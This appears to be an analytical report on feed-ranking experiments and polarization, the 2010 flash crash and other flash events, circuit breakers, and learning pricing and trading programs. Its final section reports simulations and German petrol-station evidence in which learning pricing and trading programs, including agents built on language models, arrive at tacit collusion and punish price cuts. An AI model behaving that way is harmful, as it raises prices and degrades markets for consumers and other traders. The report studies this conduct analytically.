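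Paying individual teenagers to leave an app would test the effect of the time they spend on it, but the results could be misleading. A teenager who leaves alone may lose touch with friends who stay, and could feel worse even if the whole group would be happier without the app. A better test would assign entire schools to different conditions and track sleep, depression and friendships for months. It would also need to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having the app at all, because the two need different remedies.

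### What people believe

Many of the experiments measure affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
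| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected | Meta changed the ranked feed during the test |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Untrustworthy sources removed for half of nearly 16,000 users | 3 months | None detected | Removed very few posts |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts for 1,256 X users | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | No later follow-up |
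| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings for 9,386 users of three platforms | 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Desktop computers only, and many missed the last survey |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off for 4,965 X users | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when switched on | Users had chosen their original feeds |

The experiments with Meta mostly found no effect. Neither removing reshares nor cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months changed political attitudes. Andy Guess discussed the second experiment in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no change in belief in false claims, trust in the media or polarization. They also found no effect among the heaviest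 consumers of those sources, though these estimates are less precise.

That last experiment was a weak test of what misinformation does, because it removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and Meta was already cleaning up the feed with its emergency measures. The result suggests that a platform will not change many minds by removing known offenders for three months, but those offenders may have influenced people in the years before.

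Piccardi and colleagues aimed more directly at posts likely to polarize people. A language model checked each political post for eight signs, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds, and the extension reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%.

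Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. The true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. A fluke is less likely because the group that saw more hostile posts became colder. Most participants said they noticed no change in their feeds, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

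The five rankings in Stray and colleagues' experiment promoted different kinds of "prosocial" posts with the help of language models. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another mixed in news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. These two reduced polarization by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.027 across all five. The researchers found no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

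The average result is weak evidence by itself, because Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten outcomes. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time even if the rankings had no effect. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found, so a small effect is more likely than none.

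US affective polarization has risen by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the smaller gap of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of that rise. This sounds larger than 0.027 standard deviations, though both describe much the same change. A change of that size would move a person in the middle of the population past about 1% of other people.

Stray and colleagues' results are compatible with the lack of a detectable effect in the Facebook experiment with chronological feeds. The smallest change in polarization that experiment could detect was about 0.03 standard deviations, slightly more than the average effect of the five new rankings, so it could have missed an effect of that size. A chronological feed also does not single out hostile posts, so there is less reason to expect it to reduce hostility.

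### Why turning a feed off may not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues found another possible reason for the earlier results. Some of their participants already used X's chronological feed, and the rest used the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one of the two feeds, so they could measure the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

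Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Across all the questions on policies and current events, their views became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change.

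Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The estimated change in people's views was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Fully reversing the ranking's effect would have made views about 0.12 standard deviations more liberal, and the estimate was precise enough to make that very unlikely.

The accounts people follow may explain the difference. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, and the ranked feed leads her to follow ten activists too. If she then switches to the chronological feed, she still sees the activists' posts. An experiment that compares her with someone who stayed on the ranked feed may show little effect, even though the ranking had already changed what she reads.

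Participants who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment began.

Another possibility is that people who chose the chronological feed, having actively rejected X's default, react differently to the ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. Only about 1,200 of their participants were in the group for whom switching the ranking on was a change. A test on people who had never used any ranked feed would be more convincing, though such people are now hard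 to find.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the effects small in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, but noted that they appeared after only seven weeks. The direction of the effects depends on what X's ranking promoted in 2023, so there is no reason to expect other feeds to make people more conservative.

None of this is good evidence that feeds turn ordinary people into extremists. YouTube became the standard example of that danger because its recommendations seemed to lead viewers down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. Milli and colleagues summarize later studies, which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many were looking for them. Stray and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues, published in 2025, in which brief exposure to one-sided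 YouTube recommendations had limited effects on polarization, but they warn that experiments on simulated platforms may not carry over to real use.

But averages are a poor way to look for rare radicalization. If a feed made one user in 1,000 feel 50 degrees colder towards the other party, the average would change by only 0.05 degrees, too little for any of these experiments to detect. On a platform with 100 million users, that feed would affect 100,000 people this way. Finding them would require much larger samples or detailed histories of people who became extremists, and the histories alone could not show what would have happened without the feed.

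### What a better ranking costs the company

Critics of the profit motive argue that companies keep harmful rankings because people would spend less time on their platforms with better ones. Experimental results are mixed. With the new rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts lower in the feed.

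An outside change increased the time people spent on X, so X's ranking had not already maximized it. X could apparently have had both a less polarizing feed and more use. Facebook's ranking seems to have been better tuned, which fits Zuckerberg's reluctance to accept a fix that lowered the company's engagement metric. But desktop minutes are only a rough guide to revenue, and most people use these platforms on their phones. A company might also lose more than it gained if users disliked the new feed and left after a year.

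### What tests on individuals can miss

Like companies' A/B tests, these experiments cannot measure an effect that reaches everyone at once. They changed the feeds of only a small share of users, while politicians, publishers and friends kept posting for everyone else.

Suppose a calmer ranking makes a user feel 1 degree warmer towards the other party if nobody else gets it. If everyone got it, politicians might write fewer attacks because attacks would no longer spread, and that might add another 4 degrees. An experiment that changed the ranking for only some users would find an effect of 1 degree, even though changing it for the whole platform would have an effect of 5. Both groups in the experiment would read posts by the same politicians, so comparing them would miss the extra 4 degrees.

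A Polish political party blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking change for making its posts more negative. If its account is right, users who still had the old ranking would also have seen more negative posts, because the party wrote the same posts for everyone. Comparing users on the old and new rankings would have missed that part of the harm.

Sharing between friends creates a similar problem. Someone who sees fewer hostile posts may share fewer of them, which also makes the comparison group's feeds slightly less hostile. The experiment then underestimates the effect. Norms change even more slowly. If people come to regard insults as a normal way to discuss politics, that norm affects both groups, on and off the app, so comparing them can miss the change.

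Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly for these reasons and partly because their extension did not work on phones. That is reasonable, but they did not measure it. The effect on society could also be smaller than the effect on individual users. If a calmer feed kept politicians from spreading attacks there, they might put them on television instead. If that made everyone 1 degree colder, it would cancel a 1-degree benefit from the feed, but an experiment would still show the benefit. Publishers might also learn to write posts that a language model misclassifies as compassionate, as they once learned to write clickbait.

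Russell's claims about the political consequences of feeds are almost all about whole societies. The experiments did not measure effects on that scale, so they neither refute nor support those claims, and such effects remain possible but undetected.

Experiments can also miss effects that build up over time. An experiment that can detect only changes above 0.03 standard deviations might miss an effect that grows by slightly less than that every three months. If the effect kept growing at that rate for ten years, it would reach about 1.2 standard deviations, more than the entire rise in US affective polarization between 1978 and 2020. If it stopped growing after three months, it would stay at about 0.03. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough for their results to settle, since users generally adjust to platform changes within about three months, but political feelings may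 take longer to adjust than app habits.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that ranking is the main cause of polarization in the United States. Polarization began rising long before ranked feeds existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also reached large partisan audiences. Feeds could still have added to the trend, especially in later years, and they could have affected politicians and journalists, who then influenced people who were not online.

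Experiments in which people leave a platform give some idea of its total effect on users. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment, although that measure included the news people saw as well as their feelings about the parties. In 2020, leaving Facebook reduced reported votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving also removes the accounts people follow, while switching to a chronological feed does not. But these experiments can't separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else on the platform, and those who leave still live among people who stayed.

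A platform could test the wider effects by changing the ranking for whole regions. Friends would then mostly share the same ranking, and local newspapers and politicians would have a reason to adapt. National politicians would not, unless the platform assigned rankings by country, and there are too few countries to detect small effects reliably. Elections and wars would also affect some countries during the test.

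Testing the people who write the posts would be easier. A platform could tell a random half of its publishers and politicians that it would show their constructive posts to more people for six months, then do so and compare what both halves wrote. If the first half wrote fewer attacks, the result would be direct evidence for the mechanism that individual experiments miss, and would give an estimate of its size. If they carried on as before, the Polish party's explanation would seem less credible.

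## What caused and what stopped the flash crashes

The regulators who investigated the US crash of 6 May 2010 could see the time, price and accounts of every trade on the exchange where it began. People outside a social media company rarely have such a complete record of what users saw and did. Even so, the regulators could not rerun the afternoon with one program removed, and people still dispute the cause.

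The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors use them to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall, and their price usually moves slightly before share prices do.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, is a joint report by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. According to the summary reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 2.5%, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the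 early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. The staff did not name the company, but others identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using a mix of manual trades and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for this one.

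High-frequency trading firms probably bought many of the first contracts, and together they built up a holding of about 3,300. As a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon began to sell.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
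| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its price before the fall |

In the last seconds before the pause, high-frequency firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. Trading volume was very high, but few of the buyers intended to keep the contracts. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

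Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, which runs the exchange, said the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second when several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. That is a fall of about 1.2%, so most of the decline in the final 15 seconds probably happened in that half second. The market had absorbed tens of thousands of the fund's contracts in the previous minutes, but it could not absorb these 1,100 without a sharp fall in price.

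The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, in which traders buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. This normally keeps prices in the two markets close together. On 6 May, arbitrage traders bought E-minis and sold shares, or sold SPY, a fund that holds the companies in the S&P 500 and trades like a share, which pushed those prices down too.

Trading in individual shares then broke down in a different way. At about 2:45 many firms' trading programs stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many firms offered worse terms or withdrew. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares. Small investors' orders to sell were then matched with stub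 quotes, which are offers at absurd prices that market makers post only because the rules require them to quote at all times. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

The E-mini was already recovering when this happened. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from it. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, agreed that evening to cancel those trades.

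### A selling rule that feeds itself

Under the 9% rule, the fund's program sold slowly when trading was thin and faster when trading was heavy. This would be cautious if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers, but on 6 May much of the trading was traders reselling the same contracts to each other. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that these resales made the program sell faster, which probably increased its effect on the price.

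An example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells changes hands five times in all before reaching someone who keeps it, which adds five to the volume. The program sells 900 contracts in the first minute, raising volume to 14,500. It then sells 1,305 in the second minute and 1,487 in the third. Each increase is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 times the one before, so sales settle near 900 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or 1,636 a minute.

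| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Sales per minute in the long run | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 900 | 1,710 | 2,439 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | No limit | 11 minutes |

Sales grow without limit once the number of changes of hands exceeds about 11, because 0.09 times that number is then greater than 1. The program is the same in every row, and the results differ only because of the other firms' behavior, which the fund doesn't control.

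The example leaves out prices, which usually limit a fall because a low enough price attracts people who want to keep what they buy. Some loops have no such limit. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices for the same biology book in 2011. The first seller charged 0.9963 times the second's price, and the second charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each daily round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. Customers couldn't stop the rise by refusing to buy, because neither program took sales into account.

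### Rival explanations of the crash

The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took the official report to mean that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), though he still said the fund's order sent an already nervous market into shock. CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the fund's order. It said the fund made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group was defending its own market and a customer, but its figures fit the official ones, which show that the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and about 40,000 after it.

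A share below 5% doesn't rule out the program as a cause, because the feedback loop would produce a low share at the steepest point of the crash. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current trading fell whenever volume jumped. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the program's share would be only 4.5%.

The most detailed evidence on who traded comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised and published in 2017), which sorts the 15,422 accounts that traded E-minis that day by how much they traded and how much they kept. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, investors who were net sellers for the day sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought, while investors who were net buyers for the day bought only 49,665 more than they sold. The gap of about 34,000 is slightly smaller than the 35,000 contracts the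 fund's program sold in that time. Without the program, the two sides would have roughly matched, although some of the buyers may have come only because the price had fallen.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but made it worse. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency held so few contracts that you could not tell from a chart of their holdings which day the crash happened. Their speed is what made the crash worse. When buyers are offering to take only 100 more contracts at the best price, a fast firm can sell them all 100 and immediately offer to buy at the next price down. Slower market makers are left holding contracts that have just lost value, so they have less reason to stay in the market.

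On the three days before 6 May, high-frequency firms made about 34% of all sales into standing offers to buy, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a price fall. On 6 May their share of these last sales dropped to 39%, so they were not selling just before price falls more than usual relative to other traders. But the price moved down about three times as often as on an average earlier day, so there were many more chances for a practice that does little harm in a calm market to speed up the fall.

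This study does not independently confirm the official report. Kirilenko worked for the CFTC at the time, and the regulators based their explanation of what triggered the crash partly on an early version of the paper. The account data are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues say other researchers will probably never be able to check the results.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, and US prosecutors accused him of spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders think the price is about to move. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's activity had "directly contributed" to the crash, as Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reported. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, put his alleged profits at $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016,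 but his plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation that Sarao had caused the crash. They bought data from the exchange that recorded every change to the ten best prices on each side of the order book, to the millisecond. Before the crash there were far more orders to sell than to buy, but the excess was in orders well away from the current price, as one would expect from Sarao's method. On the days they examined, such orders had almost no relationship with how the price moved next. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash and could not have foreseen it, but they could not rule out that some firm's program had reacted to his orders.

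They also compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when prices fell in much the same way during the early afternoon and the exchange handled more messages than on any other day, but there was no flash crash. A nervous market and heavy traffic are evidently not enough to cause one, which makes the fund's order more important. This and the comparison of buyers and sellers make the regulators' explanation the most plausible. Chiodo and Müller still named Sarao as a partial trigger in 2025, but offered no evidence to rebut Aldrich and colleagues.

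### What ended the fall

The five-second pause came from stop logic, an automatic rule that CME Group had installed before the crash. The rule pauses a market if pending orders would otherwise move the price too far at once. CME Group credits the pause with the recovery, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses. During a pause, no firm gains by selling a millisecond before another, and buyers with slower systems have time to place orders.

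The fund's program continued after the pause, selling its remaining 40,000 contracts as the price rose. Over the next 23 minutes, traders who were net sellers that day sold a net 110,177 contracts, and those who were net buyers bought a net 110,369. The price recovered because buyers returned, even though large sales continued.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for the buyers' return. As the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started to reach the public data feed late, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. A firm that can't tell whether its prices are current has good reason to stop trading until it can.

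They called this finding preliminary and accepted that the feed may have needed the pause to catch up. The regulators did not think data delays were the main factor. Since the pause and the relabeling came close together, we can't tell from this one crash which mattered more. A better test would compare many pauses with similar price falls that almost triggered one.

Individual shares had no such pause across all exchanges. In that part of the crash, people caused much of the damage by deciding to pull their firms out of the market. Prices recovered as the firms checked their data and people decided to resume trading.

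### One firm's error and two sudden moves

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then the largest trader in US shares, lost $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of its servers. According to Chiodo and Müller, the system failed to record that it had completed its orders, so it kept placing them again. The loss wiped out about three quarters of the company's market value, and another firm later took it over.

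Knight's loss looks more like an ordinary software error than a collision between algorithms. Chiodo and Müller treat it as such a collision, like the 2010 crash but smaller and inside one company. Knight's program didn't need other firms to react in order to keep trading, and installing the correct code on one server would have prevented the loss. A limit on the firm's total position would have contained it.

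One firm's mistake can still cause losses at others. *Keeping up with fast markets* (Salmon, 2017), a speech by the Bank of England's head of markets, describes a faulty program at HanMag Securities, a Korean broker, that lost more than the firm's capital in 2013. HanMag could not pay, so the other members of the clearing house, which guarantees trades, had to share the loss.

On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and then fell back within about 12 minutes, with no news large enough to explain the move. The US agencies that investigated found no single cause, neither a comparable error nor anything like the fund's sell order in the E-mini. Firms had been offering to trade smaller amounts as prices became more volatile, so ordinary buying had a larger effect. The damage seems to have come from traders interacting in a thin market, much as in the E-mini.

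The pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and quickly recovered most of the loss. A study by the Bank for International Settlements, which the Bank of England helped to write, again found several causes. Few experienced sterling dealers were at work at that hour, which made the market fragile. As the pound fell, traders who had sold options on it had to sell pounds to limit their risk, and other traders' automatic sell orders were triggered. This selling pushed the pound down further.

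Salmon thought that flash events had done little lasting harm, because a price that falls too far attracts buyers. He also noted that automated trading makes ordinary trades cheaper. But he could not rule out a flash crash coinciding with margin calls, which are demands that traders deposit more money to cover possible losses. The temporarily low price could then force traders to sell, which would lower prices further.

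### Circuit breakers after 2010

The US stock market had circuit breakers in May 2010, but they covered only the market as a whole, and the fall did not trigger them. Within two weeks the exchanges proposed pausing trading in single shares, as Schapiro (2010), the chair of the SEC, told the Senate. From June, if a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. The SEC extended the rule to about 1,000 companies and some funds in September.

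This kind of pause starts only after a bad trade has happened. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with a rule called limit up-limit down, which forbids trades outside a moving band around the recent average price. The band is usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Accenture could not have traded at one cent under this rule. The exchanges also tightened the rule for the whole market. Trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading stops for the day.

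The new bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The bands triggered more than a thousand trading halts that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. Some funds appeared to trade far below the value of the shares they held. Salmon attributes this to a rush of investors into the funds, but the halts probably made the gap worse. Arbitrage traders normally close such gaps by buying the cheap fund and selling the shares it holds, but they can't do this safely when trading in either is paused.

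In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% rule halted the whole market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on the first three of those days the S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt. In 2010 no news justified the fall, so buyers who took a few seconds to look had reason to buy, whereas in 2020 the pandemic gave investors good reason to think stocks were worth less. A pause can interrupt selling that feeds on itself, but it can't restore value lost for good reason. The halts may have prevented a worse fall, since the index never reached the 13% threshold, but we can't know what would have happened without them.

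Circuit breakers can also speed up the fall they are meant to stop. An investor who expects trading to halt after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%, while they still can, and these sales push the price towards the threshold. China introduced breakers at 5% and 7% in January 2016. They closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended them. Share prices had other reasons to fall that week, so the episode is only suggestive evidence of this effect.

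Halting one market can disturb another. When the pound fell in October 2016, CME Group paused trading in sterling futures, as its rules required. Some currency dealers based their own prices on the futures price, and the pause may have led them to withdraw from the market.

Cancelling trades also has a drawback, because the traders who step in during a crash lose by it. Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40 on 6 May 2010, so that the 60% rule cancelled every trade at $16 or less. A market maker that bought at $15.90 and resold at $38 would have had its purchase cancelled but not its sale, and would owe shares it did not have. An investor who sold at $16.10 would not have had the sale cancelled. Trading firms told the regulators that they had worried about such cancellations during the crash, which gave them one reason to stop trading. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer standards for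 which trades the exchanges would cancel.

### Whether any of the programs was misaligned

The fund's program comes closest to misaligned optimization. It closely followed its 9% rule, which left out price. The company presumably cared about price, since its earlier large sale had taken it into account, so the target omitted something that mattered, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete targets. But the program applied a fixed rule and did not search for ways to score higher, and with investors nervous that afternoon, the company may have thought a quick sale was worth a worse price.

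Small investors' stop-loss orders had a similar gap. These are standing instructions to sell once the price falls below a chosen level, and many set no minimum price. The orders worked as written, and some sold good shares for almost nothing, which no investor wanted. The orders were not optimizing anything, however.

Most of the other programs did what their owners wanted. High-frequency firms wanted to hold few contracts and to sell before the price dropped, and their programs did both. Price movements after their sales suggest that they made money as prices fell. Programs that stopped trading protected their owners as designed, and Sarao's orders served his interests. Knight's program benefited nobody, but the cause was a bug rather than a mistaken target. The public wanted an orderly market, and no program in these cases had that as its target.

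Judging by the five-hour sale, a minimum price in the fund's program would probably have prevented the 2010 crash. The crash might also have been avoided if high-frequency firms had been willing to hold more contracts, or if the exchange had paused trading a minute earlier, so it does not look like a case of one defective program. Testing the program in a quiet market would not have revealed the danger, because under the 9% rule it would have sold slowly there. In this respect, the 2010 crash supports Hammond and colleagues' argument that a market can fail even when each program works as intended. Knight's loss does not support it, because testing that one firm's servers would have revealed the problem.

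The 2010 crash is a limited precedent for AI agents that each behave as intended but together produce something nobody wanted. It is limited because the E-mini programs followed rules their owners had chosen, and the exchange could stop all of them at once. An essay on AI agents published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes this risk, but it uses the crash earlier as a precedent for agents that fail to communicate and coordinate, and gives the cost as a brief $1 trillion fall in share values. The crash is a weaker precedent for that failure, because the programs had no common task on which to coordinate.

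## What happens when trading and pricing algorithms learn

The mutual fund's program in May 2010 and the two Amazon booksellers' programs followed fixed rules that people had chosen. When a program learns, its owner supplies only a target, usually profit, and the program develops its own strategy for trading or pricing. Reading the code then reveals little about that strategy. If a harmful strategy is profitable, further training will tend to strengthen it.

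Most of the evidence for such strategies comes from simulations. The best field evidence is about petrol stations, and central bankers' warnings about financial markets are mostly about systems that firms have not yet adopted.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion is pricing or trading that suppresses competition without any agreement between the parties. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs can learn it without being programmed to cooperate. They simulated two sellers of similar products and gave each a Q-learning program to set its prices. In every round, each program picked one of 15 prices, and simulated customers chose what to buy. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous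 round. The programs mostly tried prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables.

The programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive price, the level at which neither seller could earn more that round by changing its own price. Their profits were typically 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round after learning had finished. The other program cut its price in the next round, and over several more rounds both prices rose to about their earlier levels. Economists call such a response punishment, though it requires no intention to punish.

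An example with invented numbers shows why punishment keeps prices up. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 a day if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $1,400 and the other earns $200.

| What the first station does | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price high | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
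| Cuts its price, and the rival never responds | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $5,600 |
| Cuts its price, and both charge the low price on days 2 and 3 | $1,400 | $600 | $600 | $1,000 | $3,600 |

The rival can learn to match a price cut from its own profits alone, because once the first station has cut its price, matching brings in $600 and ignoring the cut brings in $200. The first station's program then learns that cuts lead to lower profits on later days. This deters cuts only if the program gives enough weight to later profits. If it discounts them by a factor γ per day, a cut gains $400 at once and costs 400γ + 400γ² afterwards, so cutting stops being profitable when γ is above about 0.62. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, and in their simulations too, collusion weakened when the programs gave later profits less weight.

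Critics object that the programs learn far too slowly to matter in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, and a station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 137 years to complete 500,000. A company could train its program in a simulator first, but a program that learned to collude with a simulated rival might not collude with a competitor's different software. Prices also depend on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when programs also worked out what they would have earned from prices they had not charged.

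Calvano and colleagues got high prices across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of random experimentation, so the result did not depend on one particular setting. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies that found similar behavior in simulated auctions and financial markets, and among pricing agents built on large language models. Several kinds of learning program can therefore arrive at collusion, but the simulations can't show how often companies' own programs do.

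### Evidence from German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations did not disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers inferred its use from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

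Stations that seemed to have adopted the software earned higher margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted it. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too, so the pattern fits weaker competition much better. The researchers also reported in an early draft that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in an area had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

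But nobody outside the companies could inspect the software. A fixed rule that instantly matched every price cut would also make cuts pointless, without any learning, and a delay of a year could have come from managers getting used to a new tool. Stations that buy pricing software may also differ from those that don't, though the researchers tried to correct for this by using adoption decisions made by each brand's headquarters. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to do so by themselves. It is also limited as evidence about financial markets, which have many more participants, who usually can't see which competitor made an offer.

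### Traders who profit by holding back

Collusion looks different among traders because they profit from knowing something that the price doesn't yet reflect. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. For simplicity, assume they pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 4,000, the price rises by $8 and each earns 4,000 × $4 = $16,000. Neither could earn more by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. If they collude and each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000. One of them could then cheat by buying 4,500, which would earn it $20,250 and leave the other with $13,500.

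When both hold back, the price also covers less of the distance to the share's real value, so everyone else trades on worse information.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put reinforcement-learning traders into a simulated market. The traders earned more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent". In some settings their profits came close to those of a full cartel, as Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England noted in a 2024 speech on the research.

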